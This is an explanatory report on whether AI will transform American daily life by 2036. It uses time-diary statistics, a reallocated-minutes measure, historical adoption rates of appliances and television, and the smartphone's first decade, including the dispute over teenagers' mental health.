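# Will daily life in 2036 resemble 2016, or will AI have transformed it?

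## What the question asks and how change in daily life is measured

Forecasts differ on how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change daily life in the near future. On one view, people in 2036 will still go to work, cook dinner and watch something on a screen, as they did in 2016, but with better software in the background. On another, AI will by then have taken over much of paid work and changed how people spend their free time and with whom. Ten of the twenty years between 2016 and 2036 have passed, so part of the answer can be found in existing statistics.

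The case for a large change rests mostly on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using software or a user's accounts. A chatbot can draft a letter on request, while an agent can also look up the address, send the letter and deal with the reply. No such systems were in ordinary use in 2016, so no earlier decade is an exact guide to the next one.

A forecaster can still start from a base rate, which is how often or how much something happened in comparable past cases. For example, someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take would do well to ask how long the neighbors' renovations took before studying the plans. For daily life, the comparable cases are earlier decades, which also brought new machines, and the forecaster needs a number for how much an ordinary day changed in each.

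Time diaries measure change in daily life in minutes. A time diary is a survey record of everything a person did in one day and how long each activity took. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the time for a new habit has to come from an old one, and time diaries record both the increase and the decrease.

### How the American survey works

Most of the evidence here is American because the United States has a yearly time diary. The American Time Use Survey has run since 2003, and according to *Increasing the Usability of the American Time Use Survey* (2025), it is the only nationally representative time diary in the world that comes out every year. European countries collect richer diaries, but in waves. *Time Use Diary Design for Our Times* (Sullivan, Gershuny and Lamote de Grignon Perez, 2025) dates these to 1999–2006, 2009–2015 and 2019–2025. No wave includes 2016, so the European diaries don't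 allow a clean comparison of 2016 with 2025.

The Census Bureau picks one person aged 15 or over from each sampled household and telephones that person once. The interviewer goes through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., asking what the person did and for how long. People list 19 activities on average. Coders sort the answers into more than 400 detailed codes, which the published tables combine into twelve broad categories. Travel counts as part of the activity it is for, so a commute counts as work and a drive to the stadium as leisure.

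The tables cover only the primary activity, the main thing a person was doing at a given moment. The "average day" is an average over everybody, including retired people and students, and over all seven days of the week. That is why average work time is little more than three hours, although full-time workers put in about eight on the days they work.

### An average day in 2016 and in 2025

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2017), which covers 2016, and *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025. The last column is the difference between the two years, converted to minutes.

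| Activity, with related travel | 2016 (hours) | 2025 (hours) | Change (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care, including sleep | 9.58 | 9.80 | +13.2 |
| Eating and drinking | 1.17 | 1.21 | +2.4 |
| Household activities | 1.82 | 1.99 | +10.2 |
| Purchasing goods and services | 0.76 | 0.69 | −4.2 |
| Caring for household members | 0.52 | 0.49 | −1.8 |
| Caring for people outside the household | 0.21 | 0.15 | −3.6 |
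| Work and work-related activities | 3.61 | 3.32 | −17.4 |
| Education | 0.49 | 0.44 | −3.0 |
| Organizational, civic and religious activities | 0.32 | 0.28 | −2.4 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.13 | 5.16 | +1.8 |
| Telephone calls, mail and e-mail | 0.16 | 0.19 | +1.8 |
| Other | 0.22 | 0.27 | +3.0 |

Time spent working fell most, by 17 minutes a day. Employed people who worked on a given day put in about the same hours, 7.63 in 2016 and 7.66 in 2025, but fewer people were working on any given day. Among those with jobs, the share fell from 68.4 to 65.5 percent. Nearly all of the drop in work time was among men, whose average fell by 34 minutes a day, compared with 2 for women. An aging population probably explains some of the drop, since people aged 65 to 74 average just over an hour of work a day, but it can't explain all of it, because the averages for people aged 25 to 34 and 35 to 44 also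 fell, by 18 and 14 minutes.

Time spent sleeping rose by 14 minutes, from 8.79 to 9.03 hours, which accounts for the whole rise in personal care. The survey counts naps and lying awake as sleep. Time spent on household activities rose by 10 minutes, mostly because preparing meals and cleaning up after them went from 35 to 43 minutes. Time spent on cleaning and laundry barely changed.

Total leisure time was almost flat, but how people spent it changed in ways the total doesn't show. Television fell from 164 to 157 minutes, while games and leisure computer use, a category that includes social media, rose from 25 to 37. Among people aged 15 to 19, that category rose from 55 to 92 minutes.

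The 2025 release compares time spent socializing only with 2015, showing a fall from 41 minutes to 35. The 2016 tables put the figure at 39 minutes, so these numbers vary enough from year to year that moving the baseline from 2015 to 2016 removes a third of the decline.

The 2025 figures also include no diaries for September 30 to November 11, because a federal government shutdown stopped all interviewing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* notice. Statisticians used diaries from the rest of the quarter to represent the missing weeks. The averages therefore omit any changes in daily life during the shutdown, which some furloughed federal workers surely experienced, and the Bureau says it cannot quantify the effect. The sample was also smaller, with about 6,100 people compared with 10,500 in 2016.

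### Reallocated minutes

Twelve changes are hard to hold in mind, so it helps to boil them down to one. Reallocated minutes are the minutes of an average day that moved from one kind of activity to another between two years:

R = ½ Σ |m(later) − m(earlier)|

Here m is the number of minutes in a category, the vertical bars mean that a loss counts as a positive number, and the sum runs over categories that together fill the day's 1,440 minutes. The sum is halved because each moved minute is counted twice, as a loss in one category and a gain in another. If people watched an hour less television and slept an hour more, the changes would add up to 120 minutes, but only 60 minutes would have moved.

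For 2016 to 2025, taking the categories in the order of the table:

R = ½ × (13.2 + 2.4 + 10.2 + 4.2 + 1.8 + 3.6 + 17.4 + 3.0 + 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.8 + 3.0) = ½ × 64.8 = 32.4 minutes

(The published hours add up to 23.99 in both years because of rounding, which makes no difference worth worrying about.)

Over nine years that included a pandemic and the arrival of AI chatbots, about 32 minutes of the average American day, or a little over 2 percent, shifted from one category of activity to another.

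Even this figure is probably too high. Random survey error pushes some categories up and others down, and R counts both as movement, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. A rough check is to compute R over one year, when habits have had little time to change. Comparing the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2016) with the results for 2015 gives about 11 minutes. The error is far larger for small groups. For people aged 15 to 19, the same calculation gives 62 minutes, with the largest contributions coming from a 42-minute rise in education and a 37-minute drop in leisure. These figures should not be taken as evidence that teenage life changed dramatically in a year. R is usable for the whole population but close to useless for a small group in a single year.

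The base year matters as well. Starting from 2015 gives a full decade, and yet R comes out lower, at 27 minutes.

R also depends on how narrow the categories are. Splitting leisure into the seven parts that the survey publishes, such as television, reading and sports, raises R for 2016 to 2025 from 32 to about 47 minutes, because the move from television to games then counts as a change. Both figures are valid, but a threshold is meaningful only for a fixed set of categories. The thresholds below apply to the twelve in the table.

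### Three outcomes for 2036

A reallocation of under 45 minutes between 2016 and 2036 counts as continuity, 45 to 90 minutes as a large change, and over 90 as a break. No statistical agency sets these thresholds. They are this reference's own choice, and 40 and 100 minutes would be equally defensible.

Paid work gives a sense of their size. Americans aged 15 and over worked an average of 3.32 hours a day in 2025, or 199 minutes. If half of all paid work disappeared, people would have about 100 more minutes a day for other things, and that alone would count as a break. A four-day week for everyone would cut work by roughly one fifth, freeing about 40 minutes. Together with the 17-minute fall in work since 2016, that would put R at 57 or more, a large change. A break would be difficult to reach without a collapse in working hours, because the other big blocks of the day are sleep and leisure,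 and neither total has changed by more than 15 minutes since 2016.

Change in daily life could pass the lower threshold of 45 minutes without any effect from AI. It reached 32 minutes in nine years, and at the same rate it would reach about 72 minutes by 2036, which would be a large change. That projection is too high, because part of the 32 minutes is sampling error, which does not grow with time, and because some habits drift back. Still, only about 13 minutes remain before the threshold. For the outcome to count as continuity, daily life must change less in the second decade than in the first, or part of the first decade's change must reverse.

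An average can also hide severe harm to a minority. If one worker in ten lost all paid work and everyone else carried on as before, average work time would fall by only about 20 minutes a day, even though the change would be a disaster for millions of households.

### What the minutes miss

Take a family dinner at which everyone is looking at a phone. When people report two activities at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one, and if they can't choose, writes down the one they mentioned first. Dinner goes into the diary and the phones vanish. (How much phone use disappears this way is a matter for the section on the smartphone.)

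Recording only people's main activity can miss a lot of what they do. In a British survey from 2023, Sullivan and colleagues found that adults averaged 30 minutes a day of childcare as a main activity. Including childcare done alongside something else raised the total to 61 minutes. The diary they prefer has separate columns for a second activity, place, company, device use and enjoyment. The American survey records when people have children in their care during other activities, but it leaves out most other things people do at the same time.

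For AI, the most important changes that R misses are those within paid work. An analyst who spent eight hours building a spreadsheet in 2016 and spends eight hours checking an AI agent's work in 2036 contributes nothing to R, because both days count as eight hours of work. Working from home likewise affects R only through the missing commute. R can also miss changes in free time. If Americans replaced all 157 minutes of their daily television with conversation with AI companions (chatbots used for friendship, emotional support or romance), R would be zero if coders filed this under leisure computer use.

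Company is a partial exception. For most activities other than sleep and grooming, interviewers ask who was in the room or who came along, so the raw data can show whether people eat alone more often, though the twelve totals cannot. *Increasing the Usability of the American Time Use Survey* explains that the survey does not count how many friends were present, so even the raw data cannot distinguish one friend from six.

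Interviewers added questions about happiness, stress, pain and meaning during three randomly chosen activities only in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021, so there is no 2016 baseline for how people felt during the day. Those questions also would not cover the fear of losing a job, the worry that comes up most in arguments about AI. A bookkeeper who works the same hours as before but expects to lose the job next year would fill in the same diary as one who feels safe.

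For these reasons, the report must examine whether people do the same activities in a different way, as well as how many minutes they spend on them. For each large part of the day, this means comparing who or what carries out the steps, with which tools, where, and in whose company. A change counts only if it reaches most of the people who do the activity and a visitor from 2016 would need it explained. A thinner television would not count, but an office where employees hand most of their tasks to AI agents and check the results would, even if working hours stayed the same.

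This test is less precise than R. It has no formula or threshold, so two reasonable people could apply it to the same evening and disagree. It also needs other evidence, chiefly surveys of which tools people use and for what, and for AI agents those go back only a few years. The two tests can give opposite results, and much of the disagreement about 2036 comes from confusing them. If R is 40 in a year when AI agents do most of the booking, drafting and form-filling, there would be continuity in how people spend their time but a transformation in how they get things done. Someone who predicts little change and someone who predicts that everything will change could both be describing that year.

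## How fast earlier inventions changed the household

A household machine can't change daily life until people have it at home, and most of the machines in American homes took decades to spread. Economists describe this spread with an adoption curve, an S-shaped line that shows a few households buying early, many buying within a short period, and the rest buying slowly. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) trace the method to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest.

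### The arithmetic of adoption

The formula for the curve is

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where A(t) is the share of households that own a thing in year t, K is the share that will own it in the end, t0 is the year when ownership reaches half of K, and r sets the speed. One explanation for the shape is that people copy their neighbors, so new purchases depend both on how many owners there are to copy and on how many non-owners remain. Another is that households differ in income and need, with most of them bunched in the middle.

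The value of r determines how many years ownership takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. Ownership reaches 10 percent when the denominator equals 10, so e^(−r(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln 9 / r. It reaches 90 percent when the exponential equals 1/9, so t = t0 + ln 9 / r. The time between the two is 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.4 / r.

Two observations are enough to estimate r. Rearranging the formula gives ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − t0), so r is the change in the left-hand side divided by the number of years between the two observations. The vacuum cleaner and the television are easy to compare because both have an early figure of 9 percent.

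In 1920, 9 percent of American families had a vacuum cleaner, according to econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014). By 1960 the figure was 70 percent, as the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan reports in Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* If everyone eventually buys one (K = 100 percent), the logarithm rises from −2.31 to 0.85 in 40 years, so r is about 0.079 and ownership takes 56 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent.

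Television was in 9 percent of U.S. households in 1950, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, and in 86 percent in May 1959, according to the Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (1960). The log-odds of a household having a television rose from −2.31 to 1.82 in those nine years, a growth rate (r) of 0.46 per year. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent of households would take under ten years.

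These are rough fits. The vacuum cleaner's 40 years include the Depression and a world war, which a smooth curve can't account for. Television spread faster at the start than at the end. A curve fitted only to 1950–1955 would put sets in about 95 percent of homes by 1959, which is nine points too high. Farm households were part of the reason for the slowdown. In June 1955 only 42 percent of them had a set, compared with about 80 percent of households in the big urban areas.

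### From electric light to television

| Technology | Earlier share of US households | Later share | Gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric lighting | 3% around 1900 | 35% in 1920 | 1.6 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 9% in 1920 | 70% in 1960 | 1.5 |
| Washing machine | 8% in 1920 | 52% in 1941 | 2.1 |
| Television | 9% in 1950 | 86% in 1959 | 8.6 |

The figure for electric lighting around 1900 comes from *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!. The 1941 figure for washing machines comes from Cowan and includes shared machines in apartment basements. The other figures for 1920 come from econlife.

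Refrigerators spread quickly. In 1920 only 1 percent of families had a mechanical one, while 48 percent kept food in an icebox. By 1940 refrigerators were common, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century’s most disruptive technologies* (2015).

The car spread even faster, though the available figures count cars, not the households that owned them. Cowan cites a study of Muncie, Indiana, that found two cars for every three families in 1923. By 1930 the country had 26 million registered automobiles for about 30 million households. Only 125 Muncie families had owned a horse and buggy in the 1890s, so for most people there the car was their first private vehicle.

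Adoption was also more uneven than national averages show. Nationally, 9 percent of households owned a vacuum cleaner in 1920. In Zanesville, Ohio, slightly more than half already owned one in 1926, and just over a quarter had an electric washer.

### Television and the evening

No other invention in the table came to fill so many evenings so quickly as television. According to a Macmillan textbook, 1 percent of American homes had a set in 1948 and more than half had one by 1953. Sources disagree about the years in between. The broadcaster WGBH gives about 20 percent for 1950, rather than 9 percent. Using WGBH's figure lengthens the rise from 10 to 90 percent of homes to 12 years, which is still several times faster than the vacuum cleaner's.

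Macmillan's *Television Transforms Culture and Politics* puts the average viewer's watching time at more than five hours a day in 1960. Working-age Americans who kept time diaries in the mid-1960s recorded about ten hours a week, or 86 minutes a day. The higher figure probably counts a lot of time when the set was on but people were busy with something else.

For where the time came from, Japan offers a better before-and-after comparison than the United States. The broadcaster NHK ran the same national time-use survey in 1960 and 1965, and in those five years the share of homes with a television went from 23 to 83 percent. Nakanishi, in *Changes in Living Patterns Brought About by Television*, reports the results. In minutes on a normal weekday, they come to:

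| Group | Television | Radio | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in their twenties | +90 | −40 | +50 |
| Women in their twenties | +130 | −90 | +40 |
| Men in their forties | +120 | −70 | +50 |
| Boys aged 10 to 15 | +90 | −40 | +50 |

Much of the new viewing replaced radio. The remaining 40 or 50 minutes displaced little, and sleep and weekday work hardly changed. People watched over dinner or while doing housework, and NHK counted that time in full toward both activities, so its daily totals exceed 24 hours.

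Measuring reallocated minutes would miss nearly all of this, because radio and television both count as leisure. But a visitor from 1960 would certainly have noticed the difference in 1965. Nakanishi describes whole families watching television in the evening, whereas before the war the housewife was often still doing chores while her husband rested. The share of people in bed by 10 p.m. also fell from 66 to 55 percent, although Nakanishi points out that people in Japan had been staying up later since before the war, and might have continued to do so without television.

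Among men in their twenties, Sunday work fell from 6 hours to 4 hours 20 minutes because more of them had the day off. This was the bigger shift between categories in those years, and it had no obvious connection to the screen.

### Why the effects came later

Even after people buy a new machine, its benefits are often delayed. The classic case is the electric motor in factories, which the Stanford economist Paul David studied to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes the puzzle of measured productivity growing slowly just as a wave of major inventions arrived. An earlier version of David's argument (1989) finds the same puzzle in 1900, when people could have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics."

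Electric power spread slowly. The light bulb dates from 1879, but around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *Faster, Please!* So few motors were in use that they had little effect on economic statistics.

The factories that did switch to electricity gained little productivity at first. As History News Network explains, a steam-powered factory had to keep certain machines close to the engine, even if that disrupted the flow of work. Owners who went electric replaced the steam engine with an electric one in the same spot and changed nothing else. The gains came when they built single-story factories, arranged the machines in the order of the work and gave each worker a separate small motor. Workers could now start and stop their own machines, so they also needed more training and different contracts.

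These changes took about forty years. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the period after the First World War.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured a different delay, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. It averaged 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. They infer the arrival date from the shape of the usage curve. Usage climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then bends toward a steadier trend, so a country where usage is still climbing steeply must have started late. The average covers only the time before adoption begins, so most people may have to wait much longer.

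The averages cover both rich and poor countries, and the American lags are shorter. Steam and motor ships took about a century to reach half of the countries studied, but only 25 years to reach the United States, according to a 2008 draft of Comin and Hobijn's paper. The draft's most useful finding for a forecast is that, on average, a technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years to arrive. That pattern goes back two centuries, long before computers.

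Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found average lags of 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. They also found that lags have shrunk much faster for inventions made after 1990, but this is weak evidence about households. The only post-1990 inventions in their data are three generations of mobile network, for which they count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

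How much people use a technology also matters, and ownership figures don't measure it. A household counts as one owner whether it vacuums twice a year or every day. When *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, counted how intensively people used a technology, and not just whether they had it, the S-curve disappeared.

### Appliances and housework

Cowan found that American housewives did 50 to 60 hours of housework a week both in the first decades of the twentieth century and half a century later, despite washing machines and vacuum cleaners that were supposed to save time. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. The early studies were small and did not agree on what counted as housework, so the comparison is approximate, but it shows no large saving.

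One of Cowan's several explanations is that appliances often replaced paid help. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of household servants fell from about 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households rose by four million. Many families, including some poor ones, had also paid a laundress or sent their washing out, and the electric washer brought that work home.

Standards of cleanliness also rose. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing. Families began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top one to the bottom and adding one clean one. By the 1980s the average housewife washed roughly ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

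Once families had cars, grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the house. By 1974 women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

What the machines did cut was drudgery, though not always right away. One early home economist measured a student's energy use and found that cleaning a carpet with a vacuum cleaner took more effort than attacking it with a hard broom. (The carpet did come out cleaner.)

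The economist Valerie Ramey later studied the whole century. Daminger explains in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that whether household labor fell depends on how it is defined. Women clearly spent less time on cooking, dishwashing and laundry. But when shopping, family finances and the care of children and the elderly are included, household labor per person rose by two hours a week over the century.

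Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) use an economic model in *Engines of Liberation* to argue that household appliances helped free women from the home. But Cowan thinks that most women took jobs because they needed the money, and that machines and modern medicine only made it bearable to combine a job with housework.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the average for all married women could fall even if housewives' hours stayed constant. Employed wives did about 35 hours of housework a week, some 20 fewer than housewives. Between 1950 and 1980, the share of married women in the labor force rose from 25 to 50 percent. That shift alone would cut the average married woman's housework by about five hours a week, even if neither group changed its habits. In Cowan's account, the washing machine was one of the conditions for married women's move into the labor force, but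 not the cause.

### Has daily life stood still since 1970?

Some economists conclude from this history that the great changes are over. Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century up to 1970 transformed American home life in a way the following decades did not. Paul Krugman made the point in 2011 using his own kitchen. Its owners in 1957 had no microwave and watched black-and-white television, but otherwise lived much as he did. In 1918, 39 years earlier, ice came by horse-drawn wagon, regular radio entertainment did not exist, and nearly half of Americans lived on farms, most of them without electricity. Tyler Cowen wrote in 2023 that his whole life had passed in "an absence of truly radical technological change," and that AI was about to change that.

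Noah Smith quotes Krugman and Cowen and disagrees with both in Noahpinion's *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (2023). He argues that much of daily life has changed since 1990, even if the kitchen may look the same. Couples meet through apps, and people with a phone hardly ever get lost. Someone who wondered what the Matterhorn looked like needed an encyclopedia or a library in 1990, but could use an image search by 2003. Employers and dates can find things people said online years ago. Smith adds that total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labor and capital, is a poor guide to these changes because people may live quite differently without paying more.

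The adoption figures support Krugman on equipment and chores. Refrigerators went from very rare to common in twenty years, and nothing has changed the kitchen as much since. Smith's examples concern whom people deal with and what they can find out, and they are hard to dismiss. But Smith's claim that American adults spent over six hours a day on social media in 2018 is doubtful, because that is about ten times what the 2025 time diaries show for all games and leisure computer use. Even allowing for phone use during other activities, six hours must cover far more than social media.

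Both arguments also rely on changes over decades. Krugman compares a 39-year period with a 54-year one, and Smith looks back over 33 years. Smith admits to barely noticing the changes from year to year.

### Change per decade

The table below gives the rates for the American cases in minutes of an average day. The rows for television and for women's housework after 1965 use time diaries of working-age adults. The first television row is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody watched television in 1950.

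| Activity | Period | Change per decade (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry, housewives | 1925–1964 | +1 |
| All household labor, per person | 1900–2000 | +2 |
| Shopping and driving, women | 1920s–1974 | +10 |
| Housework, women | 1965–2007 | −25 |
| Television | 1950–1965 | +57 |
| Television | 1965–1975 | +43 |

The range is from about one minute to nearly an hour, and the appliances people bought to save time are at the bottom. Japanese television in the early 1960s was faster, with 90 to 130 minutes in five years, but people had previously spent much of that time on radio.

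The last row is the most useful for 2036. Between 1965 and 1975, total free time and television viewing each grew by about five hours a week. The minutes reallocated can't be fewer than the change in any one category, so at least 43 minutes of the average day moved in that decade, compared with 32 between 2016 and 2025. If another 43 minutes move by 2036, the total since 2016 will be 75, or less if some of the changes cancel out. That would be a large change. A break would require about 58 minutes to move between categories in the coming decade, and no household invention in these cases did that in ten years.

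## What the smartphone changed in its first ten years

The smartphone is the closest recent precedent for AI in daily life, because people use it at all hours and for nearly everything. Apple announced the iPhone on January 9, 2007. American time diaries for 2007 and 2017, which span almost exactly the iPhone's first decade, suggest much less change than a tenth-anniversary article in The Conversation (2017), which asserted that no facet of life had escaped change.

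### Adoption

About 1 in 10 American mobile subscribers had a smartphone in 2008 and 1 in 4 in 2010, according to Proximic's *U.S. Smartphone vs. Non-Smartphone Subscriber Share* (2010). The audience-measurement company Nielsen put the share at 28 percent in the third quarter of 2010. Figures for all adults begin in 2011 with Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership*. The table uses the last smartphone figure for each year shown.

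| Survey date | US adults with a smartphone |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% |
| December 2012 | 45% |
| October 2013 | 58% |
| December 2014 | 59% |
| November 2015 | 69% |
| November 2016 | 77% |
| January 2018 | 77% |
| February 2021 | 85% |
| June 2025 | 91% |

Smartphone ownership grew by 7.7 percentage points a year between May 2011 and November 2016, slightly slower than television ownership in the 1950s. Assuming everyone eventually buys a smartphone, an adoption curve fitted to those two dates gives about 13 years for the rise from 10 to 90 percent, compared with under ten for television. The comparison slightly favors television, since one set served a whole household and every adult needs a separate phone. Even so, the smartphone did not spread at an unprecedented speed.

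The rest of the world was a few years behind, and most people did not own a smartphone during the device's first decade. ITU (2018), the United Nations telecommunications agency, counted 4 mobile-broadband subscriptions per 100 people in 2007 and 69 in 2018. Subscriptions overstate the number of users, because many people have more than one. DeGrasse's *Ericsson Mobility Report highlights global growth* reports 3.9 billion smartphone subscriptions in 2016, but The Conversation put ownership at only 43 percent of the world's adults at about that time. More than half of the world's people owned a smartphone by 2023, according to the industry association GSMA (2023).

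### What people did on their phones

American adults spent 3.3 hours a day on mobile devices in 2017, out of 5.9 hours with digital media, according to eMarketer's *A Deeper Dive into Six of Mary Meeker's 2018 Internet Trends* (2018). MediaPost cites estimates that daily phone use rose from 20 minutes in 2009 to 226 in 2019, while television viewing fell from 266 minutes to 216. These figures come from market researchers, who count an hour of scrolling in front of the television as both an hour of phone use and an hour of television.

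People spent much of this time on things they had previously done with other tools. Brookings' *2011* (2016) describes the phone as a computer, camera and GPS receiver in everyone's pocket. Worldwide shipments of digital cameras fell from about 121 million in 2010 to 25 million in 2017, according to the Japanese manufacturers' association CIPA. Aaron Smith's survey report *U.S. Smartphone Use in 2015* found that about two thirds of American smartphone owners used their phones at least occasionally for driving directions, and about as many to follow breaking news. Over the previous year, 57 percent had used them for banking.

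People also used their phones to fill time that had been empty. Smith's team repeatedly asked a group of owners over a week what they had just been doing with their phones. Among those aged 18 to 29, 93 percent had used the phone at least once to avoid being bored.

### The diaries before and after

Bureau of Labor Statistics results for 2007 and 2017 show that 27 minutes of the average day shifted among the same twelve categories, compared with 32 minutes between 2016 and 2025. Survey error alone can produce an apparent shift of about 11 minutes in a single year. The table shows the most relevant activities, in minutes per average day. The 2007 figures for games and reading are weighted averages of the published weekday and weekend figures.

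| Activity | 2007 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, with related travel | 229 | 215 | −13 |
| Sleep | 514 | 528 | +14 |
| All leisure and sports | 307 | 314 | +8 |
| Television | 157 | 166 | +9 |
| Socializing | 44 | 39 | −5 |
| Games and leisure computer use | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Reading | 21 | 17 | −4 |
| Personal calls, mail and e-mail | 11 | 9 | −2 |

The two biggest changes, in work and sleep, are hard to attribute to the phone, because 2007 was the last year before a severe recession, and the population was aging. The share of the population doing any work on a given day fell from 48 to 44 percent, though people with jobs worked slightly longer on the days they worked, 7.69 hours compared with 7.57.

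Industry estimates show television losing 50 minutes a day to the phone between 2009 and 2019, but the diaries show television time rising by 9 minutes a day between 2007 and 2017. Both can be roughly right if people kept the set on and looked at it less.

Smartphones take over three hours a day but are hard to find in the diary, mainly because it records only the main activity. Someone who looks at the phone forty times during a working morning reports work, and won't remember every glance when an interviewer calls the next day.

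Coders also sort activities by purpose rather than device. Buying shoes on a phone counts as shopping, and answering the boss counts as work. Texting belongs in the category for calls, mail and e-mail, but only 20 percent of people recorded anything in that category on their diary day in 2017, down from 24 percent in 2007. These shares are so low that the diaries probably miss many personal messages.

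In the industry estimate, people used mobile devices for 198 minutes a day. Even if all 28 minutes of games and computer leisure and all 9 minutes of calls and mail took place on phones, which is certainly too generous an assumption, about 160 minutes of mobile use would still have occurred during other activities. The smartphone therefore changed the day mostly by changing what people did during meals, work, travel and television.

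### Friends, couples and sleep

Diaries show that the average time Americans spend socializing fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day over the last twenty years (Pandey, 2026, *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*). Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from an hour to 35 minutes.

The timing of the decline only partly matches the spread of smartphones. Average socializing time was 44 minutes in 2007 and still 43 in the Bureau's results for 2014, when more than half of adults owned a smartphone. It then dropped to 39 by 2017. Over the decade, socializing fell from about 56 minutes to 44 among teenagers aged 15 to 19 but rose from 49 to 58 among people aged 20 to 24. Groups this small are noisy, and the results depend heavily on the years compared. Under a broader definition of socializing, people aged 15 to 25 lost more than 20 minutes between 2003 and 2017, though some of that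 loss may have come before the iPhone.

The US health department's *National Trends for Social Connection* reports a much larger fall in time spent with friends, from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. This is not a reliable measure of the effect of phones, because many people were deliberately avoiding seeing friends in 2020 due to the pandemic.

The change in how couples meet is larger and easier to see. *Disintermediating Your Friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) used national surveys that asked American adults how they had met their partners. About 39 percent of heterosexual couples who met in 2017 met online, compared with 22 percent of those who met in 2009. The share who met through friends fell from 33 percent in 1995 to 20 percent in 2017. The shift began with the internet on desktop computers, and the phone continued it. It would not appear in measures of how people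 spend their time, because an evening with a stranger from an app and an evening with a friend of a friend both count as socializing.

The evidence on sleep conflicts. Sleep in the diaries rose by 14 minutes, as did personal care among teenagers, which is mostly sleep. But Twenge, Krizan and Hisler (2017) compared large surveys of American adolescents and found that those in 2015 were 16 to 17 percent more likely than those in 2009 to report usually sleeping under seven hours. One possible explanation is that diaries count lying awake as sleep, so a teenager who goes to bed at eleven and scrolls until midnight may be recorded as sleeping for that hour. But the surveys rely on teenagers' estimates of a typical night, which are not very precise either.

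### The dispute over adolescent mental health

The most bitter argument about the smartphone is over its effect on teenagers' mental health. In American household surveys, the share of people aged 12 to 17 who had major depression in the past year rose from 8.7 percent in 2005 to 13.2 percent in 2017, with most of the rise after 2011. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt mostly blame smartphones and social media. Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) places the turning point between 2010 and 2015, when teenagers' social lives moved onto phones.

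The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a 2024 review of the book in *Nature* that researchers had spent years looking for large effects and had found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that where a link exists, the reason may be that young people who are already struggling spend more time online.

*The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) provides the best-known evidence for the skeptics. It uses surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Because "screen use" and "well-being" can be defined in many ways, Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis under thousands of combinations of definitions. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06.

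Twenge and Haidt object that this average mixes television with social media and boys with girls, and that the association is several times larger for girls who use social media heavily. The objection is reasonable, but a larger correlation still doesn't establish causation.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) offers stronger evidence for Haidt's side. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so the study could compare students at colleges that had just received it with students at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to put a student in the middle behind about 3 more students in every 100. The effect is real but modest, and the study measured it in college students using an early Facebook on computers, not in thirteen-year-olds with phones.

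Trials in which people quit have given results of similar size:

| Trial | What participants gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Facebook, four weeks | Well-being up 0.09 standard deviations |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Facebook, six weeks | Emotional state up 0.06 |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Instagram, six weeks | Emotional state up 0.04 |

All three studies ran just before American elections, when social media may have been unusually unpleasant, and the participants were mostly adults. In the 2020 study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, quitting freed about an hour a day. People spent some of it with family and friends and some watching television alone.

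Castelo and colleagues (2025) reported a more striking result in *PNAS Nexus*. They asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, leaving calls and texts, and 91 percent improved on at least one of three outcomes: well-being, mental health or attention. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if each outcome were an independent coin toss, 87.5 percent of people would improve on at least one. The average improvements are better evidence, though they come from volunteers who knew they were cutting down and may have expected to feel better.

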